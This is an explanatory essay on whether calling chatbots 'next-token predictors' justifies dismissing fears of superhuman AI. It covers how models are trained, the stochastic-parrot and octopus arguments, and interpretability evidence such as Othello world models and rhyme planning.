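# Are fears of superhuman AI overstated because today's systems are next-token predictors?

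## How a chatbot is made, and the argument in six premises

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and give a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a number of AI researchers, company heads and public figures have warned that AI could become generally superhuman, meaning better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. They warn that this could lead to mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Many people think these fears are overblown, and a common reason they give is that a chatbot only predicts the next word. The dispute became political in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and critics replied that talk of catastrophe distracted from problems regulators could act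 on.

The case for dismissing fears of superhuman AI rests on a technical description of chatbots. The technique is simple enough to explain in full, except for what happens inside the network.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000.

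For any text it receives, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

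The program usually draws a token at random, in line with the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin explain that always picking the most likely token makes the text bland and repetitive. But if the program draws from the raw probabilities, odd tokens spoil sentences too often, because each one is rare but there are so many of them. Developers balance these two problems with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by this number before converting the scores to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

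Probabilities for single tokens also fix the probability of any longer passage, through the chain rule:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

The bar means "given". Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat", and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.5, then "the" 0.8 after "on", then "mat" 0.9 after "on the". The probability of the continuation "on the mat" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The rule is exact and holds at any length, so a model that predicts one token at a time still assigns a probability to every possible essay or computer program.

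Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, which engineers call the loss. For one token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Certainty in the right token would cost nothing, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over a passage of T tokens the training program takes the average:

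loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

For "on the mat" the three costs are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the average is 0.34.

### Pretraining, and what a base model does with a question

The first stage, pretraining, lowers that average over a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. Nobody has to label anything, because that token is the right answer. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, would alter the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3, an ancestor of the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights.

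Many things a model can learn help it predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history. Prejudice helps too, since a model trained on many instances of "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with men.

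This stage produces a base model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared such a model to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which it has since replaced.

Few chatbot users have ever used a base model. The journalist Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), which disputes the claim that chatbots merely predict words, shows readers what one does. Piper ran the GPT-2 base model on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". A chatbot would name Rutherford B. Hayes, but GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", then added that this invented person went to Congress in 1887. In text from the web, a fragment like Piper's is more often followed by further detail about somebody than by a name.

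Piper then added "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a rambling account of a Mrs. Taylor, an unanswered question and a letter from 1881. When asked to say something racist, it produced a passage resembling an online argument about racism, without complying or refusing.

GPT-2 is small and old, as Piper concedes, and a modern base model would write far more sensible continuations. A base model can also answer questions if the text makes an answer the natural continuation. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:", and the most likely next tokens should be "Charles" and "Darwin". But the GPT-2 demonstration shows that a base model does not reliably treat a question as something to answer. Developers train it to do so afterwards.

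### Post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it follow instructions and solve problems. It usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect many instructions, each paired with a good response, and continue training the model on them with the same loss as before, except that the training program counts the loss only on the response. The model therefore learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on a model for command-line work, describes this method. Its developers also count the loss on the tokens the model uses to call outside software, so at this stage the model learns to use tools as one more kind of text to predict.

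The next stages use reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, the answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No reference text specifies what the next token should be.

In the older form of this training, the score comes from human approval. People see two responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. In the textbook's example, the request is for help embezzling money, and the preferred response declines. Because people cannot judge every answer a model writes in training, developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the judges' preferences, and use its scores instead. The method is still in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists choosing between outputs among the jobs the company gives crowd workers.

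A newer form of this training replaces approval with an automatic check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training in which the model is rewarded only if its code passes every test. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), all of the training problems could be checked automatically, so the developers chose this method and avoided the errors of a reward model.

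*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes training in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. As a simplified example, suppose 4 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones, in proportion to these gaps. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never sees, and its reward can depend entirely on a single result at the end. NVIDIA applied the method to web search, office work and software engineering as well as to mathematics and code.

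Training of this kind produces what companies call reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they reply, trying different strategies and recognising their own mistakes as they go.

Developers don't always follow the textbook order of training stages. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, training for human approval comes last, after instruction tuning and six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. The line between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), developers mixed records of tool use into the pretraining data. Later reinforcement learning was more stable and reached higher performance than it did on a model pretrained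 without those records. So even a "base model" may now have learned from much more than ordinary human writing.

### The program around the model

A finished model still only turns text into probabilities for the next token. The product that people use also includes an ordinary program, which controls what text the model receives and what happens to the tokens that come out. The program places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The one for Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long.

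*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the same program can give the model tools. The model writes tokens that form a command, such as a database query. The program recognises the command, carries it out, and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another command. The weights stay fixed and the model still predicts the next token at each step, but its outputs now have effects outside the conversation, and those effects shape the next output.

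In an everyday example from Piper, a video game crashed while Claude was editing its code at Piper's request. Piper told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found the newest screenshot, read the message, identified the fault and changed the code, and the game ran. Claude had also found and installed the GPT-2 base model for the article in under five minutes. The loop can run for much longer. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, the model worked on loosely specified engineering problems for days and, in the largest cases, directed more than a thousand subordinate copies, or "subagents".

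### The argument

People who dismiss fears of superhuman AI seldom lay out their reasoning in steps. The following argument combines the views of different critics.

1. **Today's chatbots are next-token predictors.** The phrase can mean that a system learned by predicting the next token, or that it writes one token at a time.
2. **Such a system recombines text and understands nothing.** The best-known slogan for this is "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for a language model that strings words together without reference to meaning.
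3. **Trained on human text, it cannot outdo people.** A model that imitates human writing can at best match the writers, and some critics expect only their average.
4. **It has no goals and is not an agent.** An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses actions towards an end, observes the results and adjusts.
5. **So neither it nor its successors will cause the feared catastrophe.** The mention of successors is essential, because the warnings are largely about systems more capable than today's.
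6. **So measures such as the 2023 pause distract from real regulatory problems.** This is the distraction claim: talk of catastrophe uses up attention and political effort that present harms need.

The first premise describes a technology. The next three state limits inferred from that description, the fifth is a forecast based on those limits, and the sixth is about politics. Piper rejects the first premise but agrees that if chatbots really did nothing but predict words, that would be grounds for dismissing both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AI might act against human interests.

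A critic need not accept all six premises. Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic*, Piper's main target, argued in June 2025 that chatbots write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Those are the first two premises, and Harper can hold them without taking any view on the pause. A campaigner against biased algorithms might accept only the sixth, reasoning that regulators have limited time even if the distant danger is real. Lin, a psychologist, agrees that the mechanism is next-token prediction and comes close to the fourth premise by denying that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, but objects to calling them mere parrots.

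## What "next-token predictor" does and does not tell us

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe how developers trained a chatbot, how it produces text, or what happens inside its network. Using it to dismiss fears of superhuman AI requires a claim about what happens inside the network, because whether a system understands anything, can outdo people or has goals depends on what it computes. The evidence people offer is that pretraining rewards good guesses at the next token and that the finished model writes one token after another. Both facts are true, but they don't show what the network does to arrive at each token.

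People can easily mistake a description of how a model is trained for a description of how it works inside. The newsletter essay *In defense of stochastic parrots*, for example, tells a story of training that it calls "overly simplistic yet defensible". In the story, the model receives "Four score and", with the word "seven" hidden, and guesses the next word. Whenever it guesses wrong, it makes a note in a "statistical word ledger", a little database that it manages.

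Training adjusts a model's weights, and the result, as Lin explains, is an approximation to the probabilities of language in context rather than a table of stored completions. Such a table would not work anyway. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences, and a typical twenty-word passage in a new article has never appeared before, so the table would have no record of what followed it. Language models still give sensible probabilities for such passages, so they must be using something more general than a list of past sequences. The phrase "next-token predictor" does not describe what that is.

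### Writing one symbol at a time

The form of the output is especially weak evidence, because anything that produces symbols in order can be described as a next-token predictor. Suppose a thousand people each complete the sentence "The cat sat". Five hundred type "on", 400 of those go on to "the", and 360 of those finish with "mat". The next-word probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the same as the model's in the earlier example. By the chain rule, a long enough table of such probabilities would completely describe what these people might type, but it would not record whether they know what a cat is.

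A program that prints the product of 17 and 24 one digit at a time, 4, then 0, then 8, also fits the description. To be sure of the 4, it must already have worked out the product, or something close to it. Similarly, a grandmaster who plays chess by post writes one move on each card. Somebody who intercepted the cards could record which moves followed which positions and truthfully describe the grandmaster as a device that puts out the next move, but that description would leave out the days of analysis behind each card.

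A more technical version of the same complaint is that language models are Markov chains, processes whose next step depends only on their present state. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that separates the claims people make with the parrot phrase, treats this one as refuted. That is right if the claim is that a model merely tabulates how often one token follows another. Strictly speaking, though, any model that reads a fixed maximum length of text is a Markov chain whose state is all of that text. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so the number of its possible states has more than 4,800 digits. Since a table of word pairs is also a Markov chain, we learn very little about how a model works from knowing that it is one.

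Developers can also change how a model computes each token without changing the form of its output. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it operate outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

### What the output predicts after reinforcement learning

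Chess also shows why the word "predictor" is misleading. *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs* (Downes, 2026) quotes Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess-playing systems. One outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other outputs the move most likely to win, and learned partly from games it generated through its own exploration. Both take a position and output a move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

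Suppose that in a certain chess position, 70% of grandmasters would play a knight move that wins 52% of the time, and 1% would play a pawn sacrifice that wins 60% of the time. A system that imitates grandmasters would play the knight move, while a system that plays to win would sacrifice the pawn, which would be the wrong prediction of a grandmaster's move 99% of the time.

Today's chatbots have had both kinds of training. Pretraining resembles the imitator's training, and reinforcement learning is closer to that of the system that plays to win. After reinforcement learning, a probability of 0.9 on a token is how often the model will write that token, not an estimate of how often it comes next in existing text. The model learned that probability from training in which writing the token tended to lead to a passed test or an approving judge. The model can still be said to predict its own next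 token, but only in the sense that a person typing does.

The comparison with chess is imperfect. A chess program can learn from the actual result of each game, but much of what people ask of a chatbot has no result that a program can check, and for those requests the reward is only an estimate of human approval. A chatbot is also trained first to imitate text, and it keeps much of what it learned that way. So "it no longer predicts text" fairly describes the aim of the later training, but it would be an exaggeration to say that imitation no longer affects what the chatbot does.

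### Piper's case and the reply to it

Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument relies on this history, saying that "stochastic parrot" described models that had learned to predict text and little else, when fine-tuning was in its early stages. Piper calls the phrase's continued use for ChatGPT or Claude "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath introduced for certain claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed people. Such claims are rarely false word for word, but they leave most readers with a false belief. Piper describes a chatbot as a machine that interprets text and identifies the response its creators would most approve of. Piper considers this description far more accurate than talk of guessing words, and less reassuring.

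Piper asks how a model could write grammatical but very surprising text on request if it can only produce the likeliest next token. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the phrase can answer that surprising text is the likely continuation once the request is part of the context. But what is likely then depends on everything that came before, including the instruction, and on all the training that taught the model to follow instructions, so someone who knows only that the output will be "likely" cannot tell whether it will be a cliché or nonsense verse.

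A reader commenting under the article objects to Piper's whole approach, arguing that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. According to the reader, fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, the hidden part of the prompt shifts it further, and almost all the information is in the base model anyway.

This is correct as a statement about output, but saying that training "shifts the distribution" sets no limit on what the shift can achieve. Suppose a base model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each step of a particular 1,000-token proof. The chance that it writes out the whole proof is 0.9 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If further training raises each of those probabilities to 0.999, the chance becomes 0.37. A modest shift at every token has taken the model from practically never producing the proof to producing it in about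 one attempt out of three.

The reader has a stronger case about the importance of the base model. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see to the work that comes after pretraining, which seems too strong. Reinforcement learning needs successes to build on, so what the base model can already do, at least occasionally, matters a good deal in practice. In NVIDIA's method, for example, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

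Still, instruction tuning and training on human approval change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is not an unchanged text predictor with extra layers on top. Lin's paper lists six misconceptions, including the belief that fine-tuning is a removable safety filter over a neutral core.

### Alexander's levels, and the comparison with evolution

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in February 2026 that the "next-token predictor" objection would fail even if everything after pretraining were a minor detail. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argues that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with the thinking the system does.

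Training selects a network for predicting tokens, but that doesn't mean its inner workings consist of thoughts about which token comes next. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, so every human faculty exists because it helped our ancestors have children. It doesn't follow that a person doing a sum is thinking about reproduction, or isn't really doing arithmetic. Alexander mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction.

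Alexander concedes that this comparison is "slightly off". Evolution is the outermost process, and its counterpart in AI is the company that designs the system to make a profit. Next-token prediction corresponds to a process one level further in, which is how the brain learns. According to a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. On Alexander's deliberately simplified account, a child learns addition partly because it lets the child correctly predict the next word when a teacher says "three plus three is". Someone who meets a tiger can best predict the next sights and sounds by knowing that tigers pounce. If the theory is right, people can do arithmetic even though they are next-sensation predictors at the level where language models are next-token predictors.

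The corrected comparison is closer, but it relies on a less established theory. Evolution by natural selection is among the best-supported theories in science, whereas predictive coding is one influential theory of how brains learn. Alexander also describes its match with next-token prediction as close but not exact. The source of correction differs too, since a brain can check its predictions about a tiger against what it senses, while a model in pretraining learns from what people wrote about tigers. Alexander leaves the differences between tokens and sense data to a later piece, but they might matter a lot.

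The comparison with evolution is loose, but it is enough to refute the inference from "training rewarded prediction" to "there is only prediction inside", because human beings are a counterexample. It can't show that a language model has anything like human thought inside. For evidence of that, Alexander turns to research that looked inside Claude to see how it predicts line breaks. The research found that the network uses intricate geometry rather than a lookup of common word endings.

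### When an explanation explains a mind away

Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it discredits a belief by pointing to the causes of the evidence for it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. (Two of the four authors work at Google.) Someone making an *etiological* debunking argument, from the Greek for "cause", accepts that a chatbot behaves as if it reasoned or believed things. They hold that this behaviour is not evidence of a mind, because of how the chatbot came to behave that way or because of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

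Such an argument can take two forms. A superfluity argument is that we don't need to suppose a mental capacity because something simpler already explains the behaviour. An exclusion argument is the stronger claim that the system's history or construction rules the capacity out as an explanation. "It only predicts the next token" is usually a superfluity argument: prediction accounts for what looks like reasoning, so there is no reason to suppose that the model reasons.

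Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if two conditions hold. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and it must be the better explanation.

Showing that a physical explanation of behavior competes with a mental one is harder than it sounds. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by tracing signals through nerves, and a friend can explain it by saying that the person was thirsty. Most people accept both explanations. Some philosophers hold that the physical account leaves nothing for thirst to explain, but that reasoning would rule out human minds as well as artificial ones. Anyone who applies it only to chatbots has to explain how chatbots differ from people.

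Explanations that appeal to training have the same problem. Predicting the next token of a broad range of text involves an enormous number of different tasks. One of them is completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and one way to do well at it is to learn some logic. A given model may not have learned any logic, but being trained on prediction is no evidence that it didn't.

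Simplicity decides between two explanations only when they do equally well in other respects. People who say that a model merely predicts the next token usually defend this explanation as simpler, because it doesn't involve minds, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. They ask the child where Sally will look for the marble. If a model answers correctly because it can represent what others believe, it should also cope with new stories about different people and objects. "It predicts the next token" gives us no reason to expect this, since it would explain a right answer, a wrong answer or unrelated text equally well. Similarly, "it is all matter in motion" applies to everything a person does but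 doesn't help us predict any of it.

Next-token prediction is compatible both with matching surface patterns in stories the model has seen before and with a general ability to track beliefs. A critic therefore can't conclude from next-token prediction alone that the model will fail when someone changes the details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this forecast comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns.

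The superfluity argument fails if "next-token predictor" refers to training or output, because neither description competes with understanding as an explanation. The argument could succeed if the phrase means surface matching, which is a competing explanation and has testable predictions. But surface matching is a claim about the network's inner workings, and neither the training objective nor the form of the output supports it over rival explanations, so the critic needs separate evidence for each model.

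Debunkers have a good case when a chatbot reports feelings. Its training on countless human reports of feelings plausibly explains those words completely, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation competes with the idea that the chatbot is conscious. But fears of superhuman AI mostly concern what systems can do, and the fact that a chess program merely outputs moves is no reason to doubt that it will beat you.

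### What the parrot phrase was for

The best-known exclusion argument comes from the 2021 paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They reasoned that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so. Grzankowski and colleagues object that a model might well learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write. They find this especially plausible after training on human approval, which rewards a model's output according to an estimate of what people prefer. They add that nobody can yet say with confidence what kind of history a system needs in order to understand.

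The artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) reads the passage more sympathetically in *🎯🦜*, going through it sentence by sentence. Salvaggio points out that it describes what the *text* is based on and makes no claim about everything the model contains. The training data are full of people sharing thoughts, but they record only the words, not the intentions behind them. Salvaggio has the most difficulty with the denial of any model of the reader, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. For Salvaggio, a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability.

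Bender, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a May 2026 post that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, that she never says language models are "just" stochastic parrots, and that she is criticizing people's conduct. This fits the paper's main concerns, which Bender (2025) lists in lecture slides as the environmental and financial costs of ever larger models, poorly documented datasets full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that can mislead people or reproduce oppression. Those complaints are about what companies build and how, and they would still apply if the models were brilliant.

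Bender also rejects the prospect of superhuman AI. *Media* lists "The Myth of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a 2025 article by Bender and Alex Hanna. But rejecting that prospect requires separate arguments. The parrot phrase is also open to dispute, even as a description. Models are trained on sequences of words, but the 2021 definition also includes the claim that they combine these sequences "without any reference to meaning". Whether that is true depends on what meaning is and on what the network has learned.

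In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, distinguished language models from the products that contain them. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* reports that she defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a guard against treating machines as human, but says that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. By that distinction, the phrase does not cover the chatbots people use or much else that they now call AI.

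Lin similarly argues that people who call a system "just autocomplete" mistake a truth about how base models learn for a complete account of the deployed system. Lin finds this mistake in the policy of the Association for Psychological Science, a journal publisher, which warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning treats fluency and scientific merit as natural opposites. Lin thinks editors should ask what tools the system had and how the result was checked against primary sources. For the same reason, Lin wants people who report a model's abilities to specify the tools, the surrounding program and the method of choosing tokens.

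Salvaggio doubts that tools change anything fundamental. A model with access to live railway data can confirm that a train has left the station, which makes it more useful, but it still receives that information as text and responds with text. Salvaggio thinks little has changed at the level of meaning. That may be so, but the system can do a good deal more than before, because it can now look up something that was not in its training data and give the right answer.

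## Whether predicting text rules out understanding

The second premise in the case for dismissing superhuman AI is that a next-token predictor understands nothing. Most people who say this offer no argument beyond a description of the mechanism. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did offer one in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, a year before the phrase "stochastic parrots" appeared. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. If they are right, we can know that such a system understands nothing without looking inside it.

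### The argument from form

The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only linguistic form, such as marks on a page or characters in a file.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and does not understand.

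Bender and Koller state the first premise formally. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression in a language and i is a communicative intent that speakers can use e to convey. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. For "Open the window!", i is a wish that somebody open a particular window in a place that speaker and listener share. They also recognise standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whoever uses it, and argue that it cannot be learned from form alone either.

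Few people would dispute that text is form, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise, which Bender and Koller support with thought experiments. In the best known, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

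The octopus handles small talk well. A then describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A mentioned ropes and nails, and A may well accept the answer. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus cannot give a useful answer, because that would require connecting the word "sticks" with actual sticks.

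In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They then imagine asking it for a program's output. They admit that this test is unfair, and say the unfairness is the point because it shows what the training data lack.

They also cite research showing that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both looking at. But language models do learn to write fluent German from text, so what children fail to learn from passive exposure is a poor guide to what a neural network can learn from it.

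In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) briefly restate the argument and add the experimental claim that models pass tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had done surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. When other researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

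The 2021 paper also explains why fluent text impresses people so easily. We understand each other by guessing what the other person believes and intends, and we do the same with any fluent text, whatever produced it, so the reader supplies the meaning. Bender (2026) still takes this view in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that testers who credit a language model with reasoning may be reading that reasoning into a series of likely words.

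That is a good explanation of why A would accept the octopus's reply about the catapult. It works much less well when a chatbot writes a program and a computer runs it, because whether the program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone reading meaning into the code.

### Replies to the octopus

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot will suggest ways to use the sticks and probably advise against fighting the bear. They can still say that the chatbot doesn't know what a stick is. But they also predicted that a system trained only on form would reveal its lack of understanding on problems like this one, and the improvement since GPT-2 counts against that prediction. The evidence is imperfect because current chatbots have learned from more than text.

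Bender and Koller considered the objection that a large enough body of text might suffice. They answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This answer assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. A learner can also find general rules, as a language model must to cope with new passages.

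Text contains a lot of structure that comes from the world. Suppose the octopus overhears the straight-line distances between a few hundred towns. With enough distances, it can draw an accurate map, though it won't know which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. It has never seen a town and needs some outside information to match the map to the ground, but it can answer questions about distances that nobody mentioned. Something similar happens in real models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites research showing that Meta's language model Llama-2 represents places and dates internally in a way that matches geography and the calendar.

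The second premise of Bender and Koller's argument is no longer true of the leading chatbots. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they say their argument does not cover systems that learn from more. They write that a system also trained on photographs or records of successful conversations could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the added data reflect what speakers intended. Many current models take images as well as text, and they learn from human approval and the results of running code.

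Colleagues responded to Bender and Koller's Java example by pointing out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output another program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would give it partial grounding. Reinforcement learning on code goes further because it rewards the model for passing tests, which supplies the link between programs and results that the thought experiment left out.

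This grounding is still limited. Passing a test shows very little about what a customer wanted, and seeing a photograph of a dog is not the same as encountering one. Salvaggio argues that a model's picture of the world comes from the way people speak rather than from the state of the world. These limits may be a reason to say that chatbots understand less than people do, or in a different way, but they are no longer an argument that chatbots cannot understand in principle.

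Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples to connect them. Bender and Koller also conceded that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. But if a system can translate accurately without understanding, perhaps it can do other things without it too. In that case, we can infer little about what a system will be able to do from the claim that it doesn't understand.

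### A board that nobody described

Experiments can help answer whether a model has anything inside it that corresponds to the world, and the classic experiment used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, not the colours of the discs on the board. You need to know those colours to work out which moves are legal.

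In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on records of 20 million random legal games of Othello. They gave the model only a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, without a board or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on ordinary games was 0.02%.

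Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares on an untrained copy of the model, so the information came from the model's training and not from the probe. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

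Later work strengthened the result. The original probes needed a fairly complicated formula to recover the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a much simpler one, which worked once the researchers labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its color. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

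This refutes the claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only statistics about which tokens follow which. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because Othello is a small, closed world in which the moves completely determine the board, while no collection of text completely determines the state of the real world.

### Rhymes and line breaks

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that people used, as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that the concept "rabbit" was already active at the break between the lines, before the model had written any of the second one. According to Anthropic, they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed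 the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme.

So a model that outputs one token at a time can choose a word several tokens early and build a sentence towards it, and training a model to predict text rewards this. A researcher on the project gives a smaller example in a comment under the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have selected a word that starts with a vowel.

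Predicting the next line break in fixed-width text requires tracking how many characters the current line already has and whether the next word will fit. A language model has to work this out from tokens, which vary in length, because its input includes no character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Scott Alexander cites, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position along a curve in its internal activity. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to different locations.

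Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same geometry in three smaller open models and four other tasks. They found it when the model could calculate the quantity from the tokens alone. When the model had to combine information from different places or interpret the text, the representations were more complicated or incoherent. The tidy mechanism in the line-break study therefore does not describe how language models work in general.

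### Good predictions from a bad map

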